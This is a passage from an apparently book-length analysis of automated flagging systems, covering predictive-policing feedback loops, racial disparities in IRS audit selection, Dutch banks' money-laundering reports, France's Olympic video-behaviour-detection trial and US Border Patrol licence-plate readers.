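| Day | Red balls (A) | Black balls (B) | Chance of visiting A | District visited | Crime found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | A | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% | A | No |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 67% | A | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 75% | B | No |
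| 5 | 3 | 1 | 75% | A | Yes |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 80% | | |

By day 6 the officer has an 80 per cent chance of going to A, although the districts have the same crime rate and every record is accurate. Later visits won't reliably correct this, because each district gains records in proportion to the visits it receives.

Ensign and colleagues use a known theorem to show that the share of visits to A settles at a value drawn at random from a beta distribution, whose shape depends only on the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, so half of all police forces that started this way would end up sending at least three-quarters of their patrols to one of two identical districts. With 20 red balls and 10 black ones, perhaps because police used to patrol A twice as often, A's long-run share would average two-thirds. So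 when crime rates are equal, the loop on average preserves an old imbalance without enlarging it.

When the rates differ, the loop eventually sends nearly all visits to the district with the higher rate. If a visit uncovers a crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent in B, patrols in proportion to crime would give B 52 per cent of the visits. In the urn model, B's share instead approaches 100 per cent with probability 1. This takes a very long time when the rates are so close. If the districts started with equal records, A's records would typically have to multiply more than a billionfold before B received nine visits in ten.

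Larger differences and software that discards old records both speed up the process. Ensign and colleagues simulated both with data from Oakland, California. Police records showed 609 past incidents in the busiest district and 7 in another chosen at random, a ratio of 87 to 1. Estimates of drug use put the true daily incidents at 3.69 and 2.36, a ratio of 1.6 to 1. The busiest district should therefore have received 61 per cent of the patrols. Its share instead rose towards 100 per cent over 1,000 simulated days, in an urn where each ball had a 1 per cent chance of vanishing every day.

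They also ran PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts crime from past incidents on the theory that crimes set off further crimes nearby, as earthquakes set off aftershocks. Its allocations varied widely between simulated years and didn't settle at the correct shares. The simulations don't measure what any police force did with the program.

### Discounting what the police went looking for

The proposed correction is to discard some records of the crimes officers discover, and a larger share of them where officers go more often. Suppose that district A gets 90 of 100 visits and district B gets 10, and that half the visits in each uncover a crime. The force records 45 crimes in A and 5 in B. If it discards 90 per cent of the records from A and 10 per cent of those from B, it keeps an average of 4.5 from each, which correctly shows that the districts are alike.

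A police force can apply this filter to its data without access to the software's code. In the simulations, the corrected urn model approached the true shares, and PredPol's forecasts fluctuated noisily around them.

Crimes that residents report also weaken the feedback loop, because police learn of them whether or not an officer is nearby. If reported and discovered crimes counted equally, the urn model with crime rates of 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B would settle at 53.6 per cent of visits to B, barely above the correct 52.4. If B had twice as much crime as A, it would get 73 per cent of visits instead of 67. Reports therefore reduce the runaway feedback in the urn model to a moderate distortion, but PredPol still seemed susceptible to feedback in simulations with many reports.

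All of this assumes that the rates at which officers discover crime and residents report it match the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues warn that their correction may fail otherwise. If officers in A search every pedestrian and officers in B stay in their cars, discarding finds according to the number of visits will leave that difference in the data. The correction also can't help a district that officers never visit, since there are no finds to weigh.

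### Whom the US tax agency audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is unusual in having a large random sample to compare with its ordinary audits. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used this sample to study about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits.

The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from a first name F, a surname S and a small census area G:

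P(Black | F, S, G) ∝ P(F | Black) × P(S | Black) × P(G | Black) × P(Black)

The researchers made the same calculation for non-Black taxpayers and scaled the two results to add up to 1. The formula assumes that names and addresses are independent within each group, which is probably untrue. Still, the estimates tracked the stated race of 2.5 million taxpayers whom they matched to North Carolina voter records.

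They then estimated the gap in two ways. One method splits each person between the groups, so someone with a 70 per cent probability of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. The other fits a straight line to audit rates against that probability and compares the line's values at 0 and 100 per cent. Judging by the voter data, the first method understates the true gap and the second overstates it. On the lower estimate, the IRS audited 1.24 per cent of Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent of others. Across both methods, the rate for Black taxpayers was between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate for others.

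Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low- and middle-income workers that the government pays even to people who owe no tax. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants. The IRS selected about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns with its Dependent Database, which combines written rules with risk scores and has no information on race.

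Black claimants might have been audited more often because they underpaid by more. The researchers couldn't test this with ordinary audits, which cover only the returns the IRS chose and often look at only one or two questions. They instead used random audits, which check a return almost line by line. They pooled nearly 72,000 of these from 2010 to 2014 and found that, among EITC claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts, Black claimants still had the higher audit rate.

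They then treated the randomly audited EITC returns, for which they knew the right answers, as a small population and simulated different ways of selecting 1.45 per cent of them for audit, the actual audit rate for EITC claimants.

| How the IRS chooses returns | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underpayment per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual practice in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
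| Largest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Largest true credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Largest true underpayment of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

The gap reverses when the target changes from overclaimed credits to all unpaid tax. Overclaimed credits often involve a child who doesn't meet the rules, such as one who lived elsewhere for most of the year. These errors were more common among Black claimants, and Elzayn and colleagues suggest that lower marriage rates and rules that exclude a partner's children contribute to this. The largest underpayments came mostly from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit, and they were disproportionately not Black.

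The IRS keeps its selection method confidential, so the simulation can't prove that this choice of target caused the real gap. But public documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding ineligible credit claims, and simulating selection with that target produced rates close to the actual ones. Prediction errors seem to have widened the gap, since it is larger for predicted overclaims than for true ones. One likely source of these errors is birth records, which more often lacked the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

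Changing the target would raise the IRS's examination costs nearly tenfold at the same audit rate. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income cost the agency about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. The extra underpayment found would exceed the extra cost, but if the agency's staff stayed the same size, it would have to audit fewer people.

The audits also produced doubtful labels. Most are done by post, and if the taxpayer doesn't answer, the IRS generally disallows the claim. The case then looks like a correctly identified error, although the person may have moved house or misunderstood the letter. Elzayn and colleagues note that nonresponse is more common among Black taxpayers and doesn't necessarily mean a claimant was ineligible. Financial Planning's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias* reports that GAO advised the IRS to exclude these unanswered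 audits and calculate how many of the rest led to no change.

### What the IRS changed

In a letter to the Senate, the IRS (2023) said its own work had validated the study's general results, and promised substantially fewer postal audits of the EITC and three other credits. It had also changed how its risk scores use information about where children live, and had begun testing two other selection methods. A Treasury advisory body, the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee (2024), reported that the IRS had stopped choosing a fixed number of cases from this group of taxpayers and now looked for the most productive ones as the filing season went on.

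Progress on the selection software is harder to judge. GAO found no evidence that the IRS had comprehensively reviewed the Dependent Database's rules and filters, according to FedScoop's *IRS’s AI system to flag returns for audit may include unintended bias*. Some of the database's risk scores varied by sex, and the IRS hadn't updated them since 2001. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA), confirmed that EITC audits had fallen, but found that the IRS had not yet defined its process for reducing the racial disparity or set measurable goals. Fewer audits narrow the gap among all taxpayers, but they could leave Black claimants just as over-represented among those still audited.

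More recent figures suggest that the pressure to audit poor households hasn't gone away. *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reports that audits still fall overwhelmingly on those two groups. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the rate of improper payments on refundable credits rose from 21.9 per cent in 2024 to 26.5 per cent, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025. *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* (CBS News) reports that the IRS lost thousands of auditors and other staff, and that its audits collected $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025. The shortage of skilled auditors gives the IRS a reason to prefer the $23 audit.

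### Banks that never hear the answer

A bank that reports a customer for possible money laundering often learns nothing from the report, whereas the IRS learns at least something from each audit. Banks monitor transactions with written rules as well as statistical models, and staff investigate the alerts. Dutch banks must report "unusual" transactions to the Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU), a government body that decides which are suspicious enough to pass to investigators. Most EU countries require reports only of suspicious transactions. The Dutch rule lets banks investigate less deeply before they report, and it comes close to making rarity a reason to report someone.

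The best recent evidence on the results is the Dutch national audit office's investigation *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend* (2026). Banks filed nearly 250,000 reports with the Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU) in 2020 and more than 530,000 in 2024. The FIU doesn't know which reports its staff never looked at. It has one relationship manager to give feedback to the entire banking sector, and it says the law gives it no basis for explaining to a bank why it judged a transaction suspicious. Feedback can help, since the FIU says one bank's reports demonstrably improved after the bank received it. But without knowing the outcomes of its reports, a bank can't calculate the precision of its alerts, let alone compare it between groups of customers.

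The auditors examined 217 reports of suspected laundering from 2023 and found that 61.8 per cent concerned someone with a foreign-sounding name, far above the share of the population with a migration background. Names from the Middle East and Eastern Europe were especially common. Part of the difference may be justified, because banks have to apply sanctions and high-risk country lists, and migrant workers are more often victims of some forms of exploitation. The auditors could not fully explain the difference and described it as an indication of discrimination. They didn't examine the banks' own criteria, so they couldn't tell whether software, staff or legal requirements produced the pattern.

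Interviews with religious umbrella organisations gave similar results. Mosques and migrant churches described more frequent and more intrusive checks than Catholic and Protestant churches did. Mosques still received questions about domestic transfers and transactions with no apparent link to cash collections, and migrant churches had difficulty opening accounts. By contrast, 70 per cent of 149 restaurant, bar and hotel owners said their bank had never checked them, although their sector handles a lot of cash and carries a raised risk of money laundering. These findings rely on what customers reported, and too few religious bodies answered a questionnaire to give reliable percentages.

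Because the reports are secret, the auditors wrote fictional examples based on real ones. In one, a man deposits €19,000 in cash and explains that it came from wedding guests. The bank accepts that such gifts are common in his culture, but reports him anyway because it can't rule out laundering. This kind of investigation can't correct a false alarm, because no realistic answer would rule out laundering.

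Nobody knows how many accounts banks have wrongly blocked or closed. About a quarter of applications for new accounts in 2024 were refused or never completed, but that figure includes people who gave up and people the bank had good reason to refuse.

### Why banks are cautious

Dutch law specifies what banks' checks must achieve but lets banks choose the method. In 2018 and 2021, ING and ABN AMRO, two of the largest banks, paid hundreds of millions of euros to settle cases over serious failures. Six of the eight banks whose supervision the auditors studied were under orders to repair their controls. The central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), supervises the banks and acknowledges that it helped make them risk-averse. EU law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them, so a customer may not know there is a mistake to correct.

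Under these rules, a bank risks far more by missing a criminal than by turning away an innocent customer. If its staff find some customers' explanations harder to verify, caution will lead the bank to report those customers more often, even without prejudice.

In 2024 the banks surveyed themselves and concluded that they generally didn't recognise the complaints of discrimination, according to a letter from the finance ministry's Directie Financiële Markten (2024). DNB's *Integriteitstoezicht in Beeld 2026* (2026), which draws on a follow-up study of 26 banks and 13 payment firms, says that most banks had defined discrimination too narrowly, but that their definitions, training and communication have clearly improved. *Tegengaan van discriminatie door banken* (2026), from the Dutch markets authority AFM, also welcomes improvements, and the AFM plans to examine more firms. Better policies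 and training don't establish that fewer innocent customers are being reported. Measuring that would require outcome data that banks don't receive.

From 2027, new EU rules will require Dutch banks to report only suspicious transactions. This should reduce the number of reports based on rarity alone, though a bank that fears a fine may call more transactions suspicious.

### When a reviewer can catch the error

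How well human review protects people depends largely on what the reviewer knows apart from the flag. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had made the software show staff some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family, so they could notice that a score didn't fit. A bank employee who sees only a payment and an alert has much less information for spotting a mistake.

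Reviewers don't always defer to a machine. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which people followed advice from an algorithm no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. But in the second experiment, the 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype of the group concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such effect, but it took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials more careful. If the second result holds in real offices, reviewers will be least likely to catch errors that affect people they already distrust.

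A large volume of false alerts may also lead reviewers to miss real ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Reviewing case files is a different task, but a reviewer who finds that nearly every alert is false also has good reason to expect the next one to be false.

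Haste can also make reviewers pass alerts on too readily. The Algemene Rekenkamer scored the quality of Dutch banks' reports and noticed that banks sometimes filed large numbers in a single day. At one large bank, the reports from such a peak scored considerably lower than its others, mainly because staff had used standard wording without explaining the case. Deadlines that DNB had set for repairs may have caused the peaks. This is one bank and not an experiment, but it suggests that reviewers under pressure choose whichever decision is safest for them. For a bank employee that means filing the report, whereas a camera operator with hundreds of alarms may close them.

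Hiding the score from staff, as Britain's welfare department does, doesn't give them more time or better information, and it can't show them the cases the software never flagged.

### Checking people at random

The direct remedy for selective labels is to also investigate a random sample, which can be small compared with the population. From 2010 to 2014, the IRS conducted about 13,500 to 15,500 random audits a year, roughly one for every 10,000 returns and about 2 per cent of its audits.

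Most of the people in such a sample will be innocent, but a line-by-line audit still takes time and may require paid help. The IRS also usually freezes the refunds of the poorest taxpayers while it audits them. Random selection does at least spread these burdens evenly, which selection by a risk model or a caseworker's suspicion doesn't.

Even that advantage weakens when an agency needs to learn about a small group. In the late-filing example, the majority has 9,500 people, the minority has 500, and the fraud rate is 1 per cent in both. To estimate each group's fraud rate to within about one percentage point, the agency would need to check roughly 365 people from the majority (4 per cent) and 215 from the minority (43 per cent). An innocent member of the minority would be about 11 times as likely to face a random check, nearly as large a disparity as the detector produced. The agency could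 spread the checks over several years or accept a rougher estimate, but it would take longer to discover that its software was unfair.

Some agencies can get part of the benefit without any extra checks. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences in strictness between officials. If an office assigns files to staff at random, a lenient official will leave some people alone whom a strict colleague would have investigated. Comparing the two officials' results gives some information about the people the lenient one passed over. The method needs strong assumptions to give exact answers, and it provides little information about people whom even the strictest official would ignore.

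An agency can also make random checks less burdensome by paying claims before checking them and by requesting fewer documents, but lighter checks find less. Auditors who asked by letter only where a child lived would never have found the hidden business income that changed conclusions about who was underpaying tax.

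## How well do cameras that look for abnormal behaviour work?

A tax agency can audit a random sample of returns to find out what its software missed. Checking a camera system this way means watching hours of uneventful video, and police forces rarely have the staff for that. France did appoint a committee to study the results of its behaviour detection trial, which ran before, during and after the 2024 Olympics. The committee's report, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025), gives alert counts for different events and users. The French systems all looked for events on a set list, so none was strictly an anomaly detector.

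### From pixels to an alert

A video is a sequence of frames, each a grid of numbers that record brightness and colour. An anomaly detector uses these numbers to learn the usual motion of a scene. In one common design, developers train a network on ordinary footage until it can predict each frame from the few before it. The anomaly score is the prediction error, calculated the same way as an autoencoder's reconstruction error. People strolling along a path are fairly easy to predict, so the error stays small. A cyclist riding across the picture increases it sharply, and the software flags the moment if the score passes the threshold. Developers don't have to list cycling as abnormal in advance. But the score doesn't show what caused the error, and a flock of pigeons may raise it as much as a fight.

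Software built on an event list learns to recognise particular situations instead. According to the Comité d'évaluation, the French suppliers trained theirs on many short clips, each labelled for whether a situation, such as a person falling, occurred. Technicians then set up each camera by drawing zones on its picture and choosing the events to detect and their thresholds. For overcrowding, a typical threshold was more than ten people in a zone, at a density of more than five per square metre.

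When the software found a match, it recorded the time, the camera and the type of event, and alerted an operator. It didn't mark the part of the picture that had caused the alert. The Paris transport operator RATP would have liked such a marker, but the national railway SNCF preferred its staff to examine the image without being influenced by one.

### What the Olympics law allowed

Several French cities, including Nice and Marseille, had bought software of this kind before any law clearly covered it. Security problems at the Champions League final near Paris in May 2022 led officials and senators to recommend a legal framework. Article 10 of the Olympics law of 19 May 2023 then authorised a trial until 31 March 2025, limited to sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people.

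A government decree allowed the software to report eight things: abandoned objects, weapons, movement against the usual direction of traffic, entry into a forbidden or sensitive area, a person on the ground after a fall, crowd surges, overcrowding and fires. Loitering is not on the list, although it is on Berlin's list for guarded buildings.

The law banned face recognition, any other biometric identification and any link to other files of personal data. An alert could not by itself justify a decision about a person or a prosecution. The software could work only in real time, which ruled out searching old recordings for a culprit. During the Games, a marten damaged optical cables at Versailles. The Paris police doubted that the law let them use the software to find the culprit, so officers identified the animal by watching the recordings themselves.

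The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, upheld the trial in May 2023 because of these safeguards and the limits on events and duration. Prefects, the state's local representatives, issued the permits, which lasted up to a month. The law said that a prefect "may" end a permit once the reasons for it no longer apply, but the Council attached a reservation requiring the prefect to do so immediately.

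When the interior ministry invited bids, it narrowed the trial further by excluding drones, which the law allowed, and software that keeps learning from the footage it analyses. The committee attributes the exclusion of this software to political, administrative and technical considerations. Because operators' reactions to alerts could not automatically retrain the software, the trial avoided the kind of feedback loop that can arise in predictive policing. But the software also could not learn from its errors, such as repeatedly mistaking a station's benches for luggage. Staff could adjust zones and thresholds, and the suppliers managed to install only some of their improvements in time for the Olympics.

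### Two thousand alerts in the metro

The four participants were the Paris police, RATP, SNCF and the city of Cannes. The first three used software from Wintics, and Cannes used software from Videtics. *Rapport d'information*, a Senate review (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025), reports 47 deployments at about thirty events, at a total cost of roughly €0.9 million.

RATP ran the software for 20 days during the Olympics, in 48 stations.

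| Event | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Alerts that mattered operationally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 1,222 | 324 | 79% | 11 |
| Abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 22% | 2 |
| Overcrowding | 305 | 41 | 88% | 1 |

Precision was good for two of the three events, yet only 14 of the 2,085 alerts mattered operationally. An alert counted as true if the software had detected what it was set to detect. An alert about a maintenance worker on the tracks, for example, correctly identifies a person in a forbidden area, but nobody needs to respond. RATP also points out that during the Games its stations were full of security and event staff, who could deal with many problems without help from a camera.

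SNCF had similar difficulties detecting abandoned luggage. It received 270 alerts for abandoned objects during the Olympics, and 168 were false. Of the 102 true alerts, 81 were for cleaning equipment, which left 21 that SNCF considered relevant. Intrusion alerts were more accurate over the whole trial, with 660 true and 233 false.

SNCF's totals need some caution because they are inconsistent. It says that more than 80 per cent of its 989 Olympic alerts were true. Given its figures for objects and overcrowding, that would require at least 685 true intrusion alerts during the Olympics alone, but SNCF counts only 660 for the whole trial.

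The Paris police kept no statistics during the Olympics, saying officers weren't yet familiar enough with the software. During the Paralympics they recorded 401 overcrowding alerts, 42 of them false, and 21 correct alerts about movement in the wrong direction. Three of seven fire alerts were false. Altogether, 55 alerts led the control room to act, though the committee credits the software with only one police intervention that would not have happened without it. Police were responding to an intrusion at Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing venue, where patrols couldn't cover the whole site.

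### One alarm every thirty seconds

Cannes tried the software on 17 cameras during its film festival in May 2024. In 13 days it produced 37,194 alarms, about one every 30 seconds around the clock, and each shift had only one officer to handle them. Officers processed 25,639 alarms and did not get to the other 11,555. None of the alarms they processed required anyone to go to the scene.

A person can't give an alarm much thought in 30 seconds. If one of the unprocessed alarms was real, detecting the danger made no difference.

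The results improved at later events, including the Christmas market. The city chose lower fixed cameras, spent longer on the settings and raised the thresholds. The software now detected soldiers' rifles, whereas at the festival it had missed some of the weapons police officers carried. It still confused weapons with bag straps and pushchairs. Only one alert sent officers to the scene, and it was for a blunt katana someone had won at a fairground stall.

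In the metro, RATP's software produced about 100 alerts a day from some 300 video feeds at a time. The contrast with Cannes doesn't show that one supplier's product is better, because Cannes was filming busy streets and its staff had only a few days to adjust the settings. The committee found that cameras generally did better in enclosed spaces such as metro corridors, and worse when they were high up or the light was poor.

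### Why a trespasser is easier to find than a lost bag

To detect an intrusion, the software has to find a person and check whether they are inside a zone. It can still make mistakes because a camera image is flat. Someone standing safely on a platform may appear to be on the tracks because their head and shoulders overlap them in the picture. Technicians can often fix this by redrawing the zone. Shadows, reflections, insects and branches moving in the wind have also caused false alerts.

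An abandoned bag is harder because the software has to recognise the object and establish that its owner has left. The French systems couldn't identify anyone, so they treated a bag as abandoned when nobody was near it. They would therefore report a bag if its owner stood just outside the picture, and miss one whose owner had left if a stranger stopped beside it. This method works best in an empty hall, but the law allowed the trial only around events that draw crowds.

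The software did worst at recognising a person on the ground after a fall. In Paris, it confused people with any object of similar size, and the police decided not to use this function in operation. In Cannes, it once mistook the pavement for a person. The software also has to distinguish people who have fallen from people who have chosen to lie down, which even an officer may not be able to do from a single image. Berlin has chosen a person lying down as one of the first two events to detect at Kottbusser Tor. It uses a different product, which may not fail as the French software did, but the French results are a good reason to publish Berlin's results for this event separately.

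The figures are almost no use for judging how well the software detects crowd surges. RATP set the required speed so high that the software raised no alert during the Olympics, and SNCF recorded only two surges. It is sensible to set a high threshold to spare operators useless alerts, but a lack of false alerts isn't evidence of quality if the software hardly ever raises any alert.

### The dangers nobody counted

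Alert counts don't show how often the software missed something. The committee repeatedly asked for checks on samples of footage, but only some users did them, and only occasionally. It also wanted staff to test the software by deliberately leaving bags or crossing barriers. RATP considered staging crowd surges with its own employees in a closed station, but dropped the idea because it wasn't sure the law allowed it.

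At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software detected two police patrols in a restricted zone. When the committee asked whether it had missed any others, the police found that no other patrols had passed through that day. The check was easy, but the police made it only because the committee asked. Two patrols are also far too few to estimate how often the software misses people.

### Would a model that understands the scene do better?

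The software in the French trial predates most commercial use of vision-language models, which can describe a picture in words and answer questions about it. The Comité d'évaluation noted in early 2025 that new surveillance products seemed to be moving towards these models. It expected such products to perform very well technically but to be complex to regulate.

A model of this kind could probably tell a mop bucket from a suitcase, which would remove many of SNCF's useless alerts. It might also recognise a maintenance worker by a high-visibility jacket, but then the software would be deciding who belongs on the tracks, and anyone in a similar jacket might avoid an alert. If the model were asked a more open question, such as whether a scene looks suspicious, it would apply an unwritten standard, as the language models did with the Ring home-camera videos. An evaluation should therefore examine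 what the model advises as well as what it recognises.

### "Limited but real"

The committee judged the software's operational value "limited but real". It found that very few interventions had depended on the software, considering the money and equipment involved. SNCF made seven, mostly for intrusions, and RATP made a few. The committee thought the software was most useful where there were too few officers to watch an area but enough to reach it quickly. For the same reason, SNCF left out stations where nobody could have responded in time.

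Dumont and de La Gontrie reasonably argue that interventions are too narrow a measure, since an alert can also help an operator rule out a danger, and that the Games were a poor test because so many police were present. All four users wanted to keep the software or at least extend the trial, and RATP said that it had halved its response time after an alert. But users who have invested in a system are not neutral judges of it, and there is no comparison with similar stations that lacked the software to show what it added. The senators concluded that the results were too limited to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and recommended a longer trial.

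On civil liberties, the committee found no substantive breach of the constitution, EU law or the trial's own rules. It did find a procedural failure. The Paris police published the order authorising the software for the start of the Olympics five days after they began using it, which made it harder for anyone to challenge the order in court in time. The committee also heard that some local authorities were still using similar software outside the trial, without a legal basis.

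Critics mostly object to what such trials could lead to. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, told the committee that the trial set a worrying precedent. France's data protection authority, CNIL, had warned in 2019 that experiments should not be a way of getting people used to intrusive surveillance. The committee replied that any later expansion would be a political choice outside its remit. That is a reasonable limit, but it means a finding about a small, tightly regulated trial can't be used to approve a larger one. In a survey the committee commissioned, most people supported the software in principle but worried about its spread to other users and settings.

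### From one summer to 2030

Parliament first tried to extend the trial through a law on transport security. The Constitutional Council struck out that extension in April 2025 because it had no connection with the original bill (La Quadrature du Net, 2025). The ruling did not concern the merits of the software. Parliament later extended the trial to 2027, with the 2030 Winter Olympics as the justification.

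A broad public order law known as RIPOST, adopted in July 2026, extended the trial again. RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reports that the Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), Article 50 continues the trial until 2030 and changes its character.

| | 2023 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Where | At and around major events, and on transport serving them | Also around buildings and public places particularly exposed to terrorism or serious harm |
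| Length of a permit | Up to one month, renewable | Up to three months, renewable while the threat lasts |
| End of the trial | March 2025 | 2030 |

A permit for a concert has a natural limit because the concert ends, but a building can be at risk permanently, and the group expects permits for such places to become almost permanent too. The Council's 2023 reservation offers little protection there, because a prefect's duty to end a permit when the danger passes has no effect if the danger never officially passes.

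In September 2026 the list of buildings and the future of the evaluation committee were still unknown. The group points out that officials had already found a sufficient risk at Taylor Swift concerts and the NRJ Music Awards. Opponents of the bill also wanted to keep the software away from political and trade union gatherings, according to an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale. A parliamentary committee dropped a proposal to legalise software that analyses shoppers' movements in supermarkets.

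The extension follows the senators' advice to gather more evidence, but a longer trial produces better evidence only if someone measures what the first trial left out.

### Hugs in Mannheim, three months in Hamburg

Mannheim's police have been testing behaviour detection since 2018, but the evaluation is not due until 2027. The software there has reported hugs as strangling, which answers one of the Chaos Computer Club's questions about Berlin. In both a hug and a strangling, two people stand close together with one person's arms near the other's neck, so a system that relies mainly on posture has little other information to tell them apart.

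Hugs are also far more common than stranglings. If a square sees 10,000 hugs for every strangling, and the software mistakes only 1 per cent of the hugs for attacks, it will report about 100 hugs for each real attack. An officer can quickly dismiss a hug, so the harm to the people hugging may be slight, but the software saves little work if officers have to check hugs all day.

Hamburg's police tested behaviour detection for three months in 2023 on Hansaplatz, a square near the main station, and later expanded its use. A test of that length can show that the software runs on the existing cameras and recognises obvious cases, but it is less suited to measuring how many attacks the software misses. At Kottbusser Tor in Berlin, police recorded 461 assaults in 2025, or about 115 every three months. If all 115 took place in view of a camera and the software caught 92, its detection rate would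 be 80 per cent, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. To calculate that rate, the police would also have to know about the 23 assaults it missed, from victims or from someone who had watched the video.

### Mistakes about whom?

None of the French figures compares error rates by age, sex, ethnicity or disability. The Comité d'évaluation had some grounds for finding no discriminatory use of the software. RATP had chosen stations that were near an event or had many connections, and the software reported anyone who entered a forbidden area, most often the operators' own staff. But this evidence is about how people used the software, and doesn't show whether it makes more mistakes about some people than others.

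The committee observed that the software sometimes mistook people who were sitting or standing still for abandoned objects, and it specifically mentions homeless people. The software could also miss a bag's owner who was sitting down or wearing clothes close in colour to the floor or wall. France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseure des droits, warned that such systems might classify equipment that disabled people need as unauthorised objects. The committee adds that detection depends on the size of the people in the training images, so error rates for children and wheelchair users could differ from those for standing adults, but nobody in the trial checked.

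SNCF's figures give a rough upper limit on how often the software mistook people for luggage. Of its 168 false alerts for objects during the Olympics, 94 came from station furniture and 35 from puddles, reflections and the like. If those categories don't overlap, at most 39 came from people. That is a small number for a large railway, but if most of those 39 alerts involved homeless people, the error would fall mainly on one small group.

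The Ring study compared groups, but it tested language models' answers rather than the kind of detector that France used. To compare detectors fairly, volunteers of different ages, builds and skin tones, some with wheelchairs or prams, could walk, sit and lie down in front of the cameras while someone counts the false alerts. Police wouldn't need to record the ethnicity of passers-by. If the software wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless actions by one group and 20 per cent by another, testing about 200 actions from each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. This would take a few days, although rarer errors would require many more trials.

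### Who spends the day in front of the camera

Even software with the same error rate for everyone would wrongly flag some people more often than others, because people spend different amounts of time in view. Suppose it raises false alerts at the same rate for each minute a person spends in a square. A teenager who meets friends there for two hours a day runs 12 times the risk of a commuter who crosses it for ten minutes a day, and a homeless person who stays for ten hours runs 60 times the commuter's risk. People with a garden, a car and a quiet place to sleep can do much of their sitting, arguing and lying down out of view of police cameras.

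The choice of sites matters in the same way. The committee gives the example of a stadium where the software watches only one stand, perhaps the one with younger or poorer supporters. It also notes that the Paris stations Bir-Hakeim and Porte d'Aubervilliers serve different kinds of people, so an operator could discriminate by choosing between them. It found no sign that anyone had done so. The cameras filmed a fairly mixed public at major events, but they may not at permanent sites. The French minister's list of buildings will therefore affect who is falsely flagged more than most changes to the software could.

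Cameras can also start a feedback loop like the one in predictive policing if police choose sites by recorded crime, because the cameras reveal fights that nobody would have reported. If recorded crime rises in a square with new cameras, police should compare the figures with hospital records or victim surveys before adding more cameras.

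## What happens when records of travel, messages and computer use are searched for unusual patterns?

A number plate reader photographs a passing car, converts the plate to text and stores it with the time and place. Software can later join these sightings into a history of where someone drives. Messages and office computer use leave similar histories. Searching these histories can reveal wrongdoing that no single record would show, but it can also make an innocent person look suspicious for a series of acts that nobody would have noticed individually.

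### Cameras in traffic barrels

Tau and Burke (2025) found that the US Border Patrol uses licence plate records to monitor millions of drivers. For their Associated Press investigation, *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, they interviewed eight former officials who knew the programme and reviewed thousands of pages of records.

In 2017, the Border Patrol's parent agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), got permission to run plate readers inside the country. It said it might hide some for a set period while it investigated a smuggling route, and would remove them afterwards. Some have become permanent. The Border Patrol often hides the readers in the orange and yellow barrels used at roadworks. In October 2025 a photographer visited the sites named in more than two dozen Arizona permit applications and found most of the equipment still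 in place.

The Border Patrol has license plate readers along the southern border and near the Canadian one, but also far inland. It has placed at least four around Phoenix over the years, one of them more than 120 miles from Mexico, and others in Detroit and on the way to Chicago. The agency normally works within 100 miles of a border, though CBP says the law lets it operate anywhere in the United States.

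The Border Patrol also uses license plate readers owned by others, including the Drug Enforcement Administration and local police forces that bought theirs with federal grants. The main grant program paid out $342 million in four years for readers, drones, overtime and other purposes, and Congress has allocated $450 million for the next four. For a time, the Border Patrol could also search data from at least 1,600 readers in 22 states through one company, Flock Safety.

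### What counts as an odd route

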